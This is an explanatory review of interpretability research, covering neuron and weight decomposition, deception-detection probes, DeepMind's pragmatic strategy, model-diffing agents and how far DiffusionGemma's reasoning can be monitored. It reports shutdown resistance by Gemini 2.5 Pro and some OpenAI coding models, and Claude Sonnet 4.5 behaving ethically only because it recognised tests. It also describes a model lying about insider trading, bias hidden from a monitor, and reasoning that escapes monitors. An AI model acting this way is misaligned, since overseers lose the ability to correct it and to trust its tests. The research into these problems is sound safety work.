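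The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their weight pieces with transcoders, small networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The weight pieces gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of parts in use. They were about as easy to interpret and less prone to feature splitting, in which one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. The team traced how the model chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets, and edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

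These results are encouraging for the 2025 proposal, but some current models have trillions of parameters. A commenter on the original post also raised a limitation that better decomposition would not remove. Someone who understood every weight of a classifier that separates A from B could not tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are, so researchers will still have to study the inputs.

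### The 2026 findings on neurons

Several teams argued in late 2026 that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

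One of their neurons shows why the output matters. It adds the name "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is simple, but these inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

This supports the Apollo team's argument as much as it challenges it. The 2025 post criticised looking at neurons in isolation, and Shone and Dunlap understood neurons better by looking beyond what activates them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues likewise judge neurons by what drives them and how later neurons use their output (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026).

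The findings do weaken one of the post's assumptions, that a layer packs many more functions into its neurons than it has neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) adds evidence from the weight decomposition she co-authored, in which these layers had fewer active pieces than neurons. She does expect such packing in the residual stream, the shared set of numbers that layers use to pass information to one another.

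But readable neurons would not solve the x² problem. Each of the ten neurons in that example has a simple description, such as "how far x is above 3", but none represents x². Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

The number of neurons is also a practical difficulty. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one model while raising its loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fragment fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

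For safety work, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Deception detection as a practical test

Such classifiers need reliable labels, which are especially hard to get for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested linear probes as deception detectors. In one test setting, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie or confess.

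Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether settings like this can show that a detector works. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes and other falsehoods without that intention. The label "deceptive" is therefore a claim about what a model believes and wants, neither of which the researcher can observe directly.

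Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without doing anything, and a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. But a poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent believes. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained on biased loan decisions while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to write more critical summaries for applicants from disfavoured countries. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model was planning to hide information or had only formed a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

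Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When the team asked it who would be most likely to write MASK's prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. This is only provisional evidence, because the question may have made Gemini suspicious. The same doubt applies to the trading bot, since the model may think that it has been asked to play a dishonest character and that no real person is being misled.

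A prompt can also change what a model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get the model to admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere. So researchers could be wrong to call an answer deceptive on the grounds that it conflicts with an answer in another context.

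Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants. This is harder with a language model, because they are unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, and its only actions in a plain conversation are more statements.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways round this. Detecting any statement that a model knows to be false would avoid the question of intent, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes. Training a belief into a model helps only if researchers can check that the model adopted it. They considered labels based on a model's written reasoning sound for current models, since a model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But these labels count all other responses as honest, so a probe could score well by recognising talk of deception, and researchers would not know whether it could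 detect deception that the model had not written down.

A probe trained on simple cases might still generalise to strategic deception, but only if something consistent happens inside a model whenever it deceives. Smith and colleagues regard whether this happens as an open question. Without trustworthy examples of deception, researchers can't test whether a detector works. Smith and colleagues think this problem is solvable, and they see promise in studying agents that carry out complex tasks. An agent's actions can contradict what it claims to believe, which is stronger evidence of deception than two conflicting statements, though this too can have many explanations.

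## Which research to do, and where to do it

Chughtai co-wrote two statements about what interpretability researchers should study. The first, from January 2025, surveys the field's unsolved problems. The second is a pair of posts from December 2025, in which the Google DeepMind team picks problems by how much solving them would help make AI safe. In the career posts he wrote alone before joining that team, Chughtai put more weight on researchers' freedom to follow their own ideas.

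### A survey of the field

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, sorts the problems into three groups. The first is about the methods themselves. The second is about applying them to particular goals, such as monitoring a model or predicting what it will do. The third is socio-technical, and covers how the research affects companies, governments and the public, and how they affect the research.

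One methodological problem is decomposition. To reverse-engineer a network, researchers split it into parts, describe what each part does and then test the descriptions, so a bad split spoils the later steps. A single neuron or layer may do several jobs, and SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Researchers have no agreed theory of what the right parts would be, and this difficulty also underlies the Apollo team's argument about activations.

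Probes, which are trained to detect a concept chosen in advance, avoid this problem but can detect something that is only correlated with the concept. If every lie in the training examples is about money, a probe for lying may detect talk of money instead.

Sharkey and colleagues published the review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. They caution that its 29 authors may not all share its views. Three of them, Chughtai, Nanda and Conmy, were among the eight who signed a much more selective statement that December.

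### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the DeepMind team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. The team found progress disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length. Current models also scheme, cheat on tasks and notice tests, so researchers can now study behaviour that was once hypothetical. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, summed up Nanda's change of mind as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

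The team's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by *steering* the model, which means adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. If $h$ stands for the activations and $v$ for a direction associated with being tested, the model continues its computation from

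$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. With test awareness partly suppressed, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

This shows that the 0 per cent was misleading, but 8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves in ordinary use. The DeepMind team considers current alignment tests highly contrived. It also points out that the direction might contain a concept related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour. The team doesn't believe this happened here, but says researchers need to check for it.

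### Proxy tasks, time limits and simple methods

The team recommends that every project have a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help AGI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Since the models that matter most don't exist yet, researchers also need a *proxy task* that they can measure now, such as suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

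A proxy can also mislead, as when a lie detector scores well by catching only explicit admissions. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal.

Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to find it. A task can also be a single prediction, for example that a small change to the prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

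The team accepts that some projects should begin with curiosity, but it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. During that time researchers can follow whatever interests them, stopping every few days to ask what they have found. At the end they look for a proxy task that confirms their insight. If they can't find one, they can extend the deadline once, but otherwise they should move on.

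The team also wants such projects to start in a setting that resembles future systems. It doesn't count toy models or tiny language models, such as the smallest GPT-2, as such settings, and it holds projects on them to a higher standard. Chughtai's earlier work on group operations and GPT-2 circuits would have had to meet that standard.

The third recommendation is to try the simplest method first. The team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when users asked it not to. Interpreting the model's internals would have taken a lot of work, so they read its written reasoning instead. They found that Gemini was confused because it had been told both to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended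 the investigation. The explanation may not cover every model, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

### The verdict on sparse autoencoders

The team applies the same reasoning to its own past work. It spent much of 2024, before Chughtai joined, on SAEs, and now thinks it made "significant tactical errors". It had judged SAEs by how accurately they copied activations for a given number of active entries. Scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be.

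The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE entries would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results on removing knowledge from models were also poor. In the Sonnet case, SAEs did no better than the direction from one pair of prompts. SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for exploration, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. It therefore cut back its SAE research.

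Sharkey and colleagues list decomposition as a central problem. The DeepMind team would judge any solution by what people can do with it, and doesn't count a lower copying error as progress.

In the companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, the team chooses topics on the assumption that interpretability is good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision. The team hopes to establish whether a particular harmful act, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring software, came from scheming or confusion, but doesn't expect to prove that a model is safe. Other topics include probes that monitor models using little compute, comparisons between models, and models that reason in vectors instead of words.

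### The case for curiosity

One objection is that the most important discoveries come from research whose uses nobody could foresee. A commenter on the strategy post asked readers to imagine Darwin or Newton having to consider only plans likely to work within ten years, and to explain how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. If a few breakthroughs account for most of the value of science, a rule that stops unpromising projects early could do more harm than good, because it might stop one of those breakthroughs.

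The team concedes that this may be true, and says its members disagree about it. It replies that researchers already drift towards curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next person to enter the field will probably do more good with a practical project. It also describes the two-week limit as a check on progress, after which researchers can consciously decide to continue.

The Sonnet example fits this reply less well than the DeepMind team suggests. The team says Lindsey's group usually picks an interesting behaviour and experiments freely until it understands it. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful during the research. The team considers the group unusually successful and doesn't expect most readers to be able to work as freely. The example is therefore good evidence for testing results on practical problems,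 but weaker evidence for letting those problems direct the research from the start.

Another critic, in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the approach fails by its own standards. Work on a model's internals takes more resources than the methods it has to compete with, which don't look inside the model. Projects survive by beating those methods on some measure, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critic advises researchers to commit to either understanding or performance.

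### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal that the DeepMind team set aside. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, compares practical methods to print statements in a faulty program, each of which reveals a little and may mislead. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, and argues that it would also be more likely to carry over to future AI systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of what would break it.

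Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or remove everything outside a circuit, and measure how much performance drops. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

The main evidence comes from models trained to have few connections. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "John" and "Mary" has more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, and each head has 64 channels. In the sparser models, Gao's team explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits also passed a stricter test, in which the team replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training distribution instead of over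 similar sentences. But the team trained these models specially to be easy to interpret, and Gao only guesses that the approach will extend to existing models.

One commenter doubted that the goal was achievable. They argued that a large model contains too much detail for anyone to hold in mind, and that even a correct answer to one question can't be relied on without knowing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. If "full understanding" only means better-supported answers, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic approach.

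Another commenter gave a stronger reason to continue ambitious research. When developers use an interpretability signal to select or train models, they favour models whose bad behaviour the signal misses. Someone who understood the mechanism behind that behaviour could correct its cause and might be harder to fool. This limits the pragmatic approach, but it matters only if the ambitious research succeeds in time.

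*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. In one version, the assistant must first compress the activations into a short list of concepts that people can inspect. It can then answer practical questions without anyone having to understand the whole network.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's team had mainly sought a full account of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This supports the turn to practical problems. It also means that reading a model's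 written reasoning, the method that settled the Gemini shutdown case, may work less often, so the simplest adequate method may increasingly be one that looks inside the model.

### Agents that compare two models

The DeepMind team's 2026 studies show the kind of research its strategy produces. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Chughtai and his colleagues had a language model look for differences between two others. This agent writes its own prompts, so it can look for differences that the designers of ordinary tests didn't think to measure. It can request up to five answers at a time from both models, for up to ten turns. It must start by assuming that the models are identical and report a difference only if the evidence is strong.

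The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings. When asked for instructions for serious violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to its refusal, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. In stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne.

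To check the agent's reliability, the team secretly gave one of two identical models an instruction that applied only in certain cases. In one test, the model had to reply in French to prompts under 30 words. The agent reported that the model used French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which the team counted as fully correct. In general, the agent identified the changed behaviour more reliably than the condition that triggered it. When the changes were subtle, such as answers about 10 per cent longer, it almost always beat an agent that could see only one model. It seldom reported differences between two identical models.

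The agent failed on a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. It never found this assumption, but did find that the altered model gave shorter answers with less formatting. The team attributes the failure to the altered model's many side effects. That is plausible, since the differences the team checked held up, but an auditor looking for a secret behaviour would still have missed it.

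The study uses no information from inside the models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) independently supports starting with such methods. It compared a plain language-model pipeline with one based on SAEs, using two models' answers to 1,000 real chatbot prompts.

### The transparency of DiffusionGemma

The companion post predicted that AI developers would probably move to models that reason in vectors, and that monitoring written reasoning would then stop working. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that partly works this way. Chughtai is one of its three primary contributors.

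Most language models write one word fragment, or token, at a time. DiffusionGemma fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole block, in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the draft text and a vector for each position. The vector is an average of the directions $e_v$ that stand for each possible token $v$, weighted by the probability $p_v$ that the model gives it:

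$$s = \sum_v p_v e_v$$

Engels and colleagues measured DiffusionGemma's *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of calculations it can carry out without passing through something people can read. If nobody can read what passes between rounds, all 48 rounds form a single chain with a depth of up to 608,016. That is 28.6 times the limit for the matching ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which is 21,235. If people can read what passes between rounds, DiffusionGemma's limit drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which reduces the worst-case depth to about a third of 608,016.

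To find out which figure applies, the team kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent in each vector and removed the information about the rest. Performance on coding, maths and science benchmarks did not fall. On 800 real user prompts, more than 85 per cent of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same or a nearby position, even in the first rounds. The vectors that matter are therefore mostly rough drafts of the answer, and the lower figure is more accurate.

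A readable draft doesn't always show how the model reached its answer. In one experiment, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" in place of any number that ended in 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who read only the final text would miss a step that the calculation needed.

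Monitors that read full responses did about equally well on both models. Engels and colleagues note that this may be partly because long responses fill many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order. They also warn that the result depends on this model's design, which keeps its vectors close to the directions for real tokens. Different training could make a future model much harder to read.

### Chughtai's advice on careers

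In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from November 2024, Chughtai argues that applying is worthwhile for its option value. An application takes a few days to a few weeks of work, plus a fee of around $80 per programme. The applicant may then have a funded place the following September, and can decide at that point whether to take it. His advice is for junior safety researchers without firm plans, and he says applying can make sense even for those who doubt they want a PhD.

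Chughtai also gives reasons for doing a PhD. He says the field lacks people who can start and lead new lines of research, and a PhD lets students test their own ideas. It also offers more stability than short-term grants and much more intellectual freedom than a job. He had applied the year before while unsure about doing one, received a few good offers and become "quite excited" about going. Five weeks after the post, he announced that he was joining a frontier lab.

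The best objection in the comments was about the time needed to apply. One reader pointed out that many deadlines were only two weeks away, while two chatbots had estimated that a single application would take about 40 to 60 hours over four to six weeks. Others replied that these estimates were far too high, and one had won an offer after applying in two weeks. Nanda suggested drafting reference letters for busy referees to edit, and the sceptical reader decided to apply. The objection weakened the case for applying that year more than the case for keeping the option open. One of those who replied agreed that the advice would have been more useful earlier in the year.

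In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, from January 2025, Chughtai lists the considerations he weighed before accepting an offer from a frontier lab. His reasons for joining include access to unreleased models and computing power, strong colleagues, and a shorter route from research to the systems that matter. His reasons against are that a lab may use safety work for publicity, that many other people want the same jobs, and that each lab may be bringing a dangerous technology closer.

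He also lists "low intellectual freedom". He expects lab researchers who aren't senior to have most of their impact by speeding up someone else's agenda. He observes that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs. His example is AI control, the study of how to use possibly misaligned models safely, which Redwood Research pioneered.

Ryan Carey replied that people join labs mainly for non-altruistic reasons, because labs offer more money and status than other employers. Chughtai answered that he had included both under career capital, but perhaps should have listed them separately. Another commenter thought he had neglected the race between labs and the biases that attract people to them. This is the more serious criticism, because someone who wants the job may give too much weight to every other argument for it. Chughtai warns that a lab's financial incentives can distort its employees'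 judgement, but says less about how they might distort an applicant's. One lab researcher reported having had a "shocking amount" of freedom, but called the experience unrepresentative.

Chughtai's solo posts and the DeepMind team's strategy give different advice to someone with an unusual idea. Chughtai recommends finding a place that allows long, risky exploration, and suggests that the field needs more original bets. The team asks that research be linked to safety and show some sign of success within weeks. A PhD student could follow both by choosing the question freely and testing the answers on a proxy task, but an idea that takes years to show results would fit only Chughtai's advice.

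Chughtai was one of eight authors and may not agree with everything in the team's strategy. He predicted that working at a lab would change a person's views, usually towards those of the people around them. He does not say in either December post whether that happened to him.
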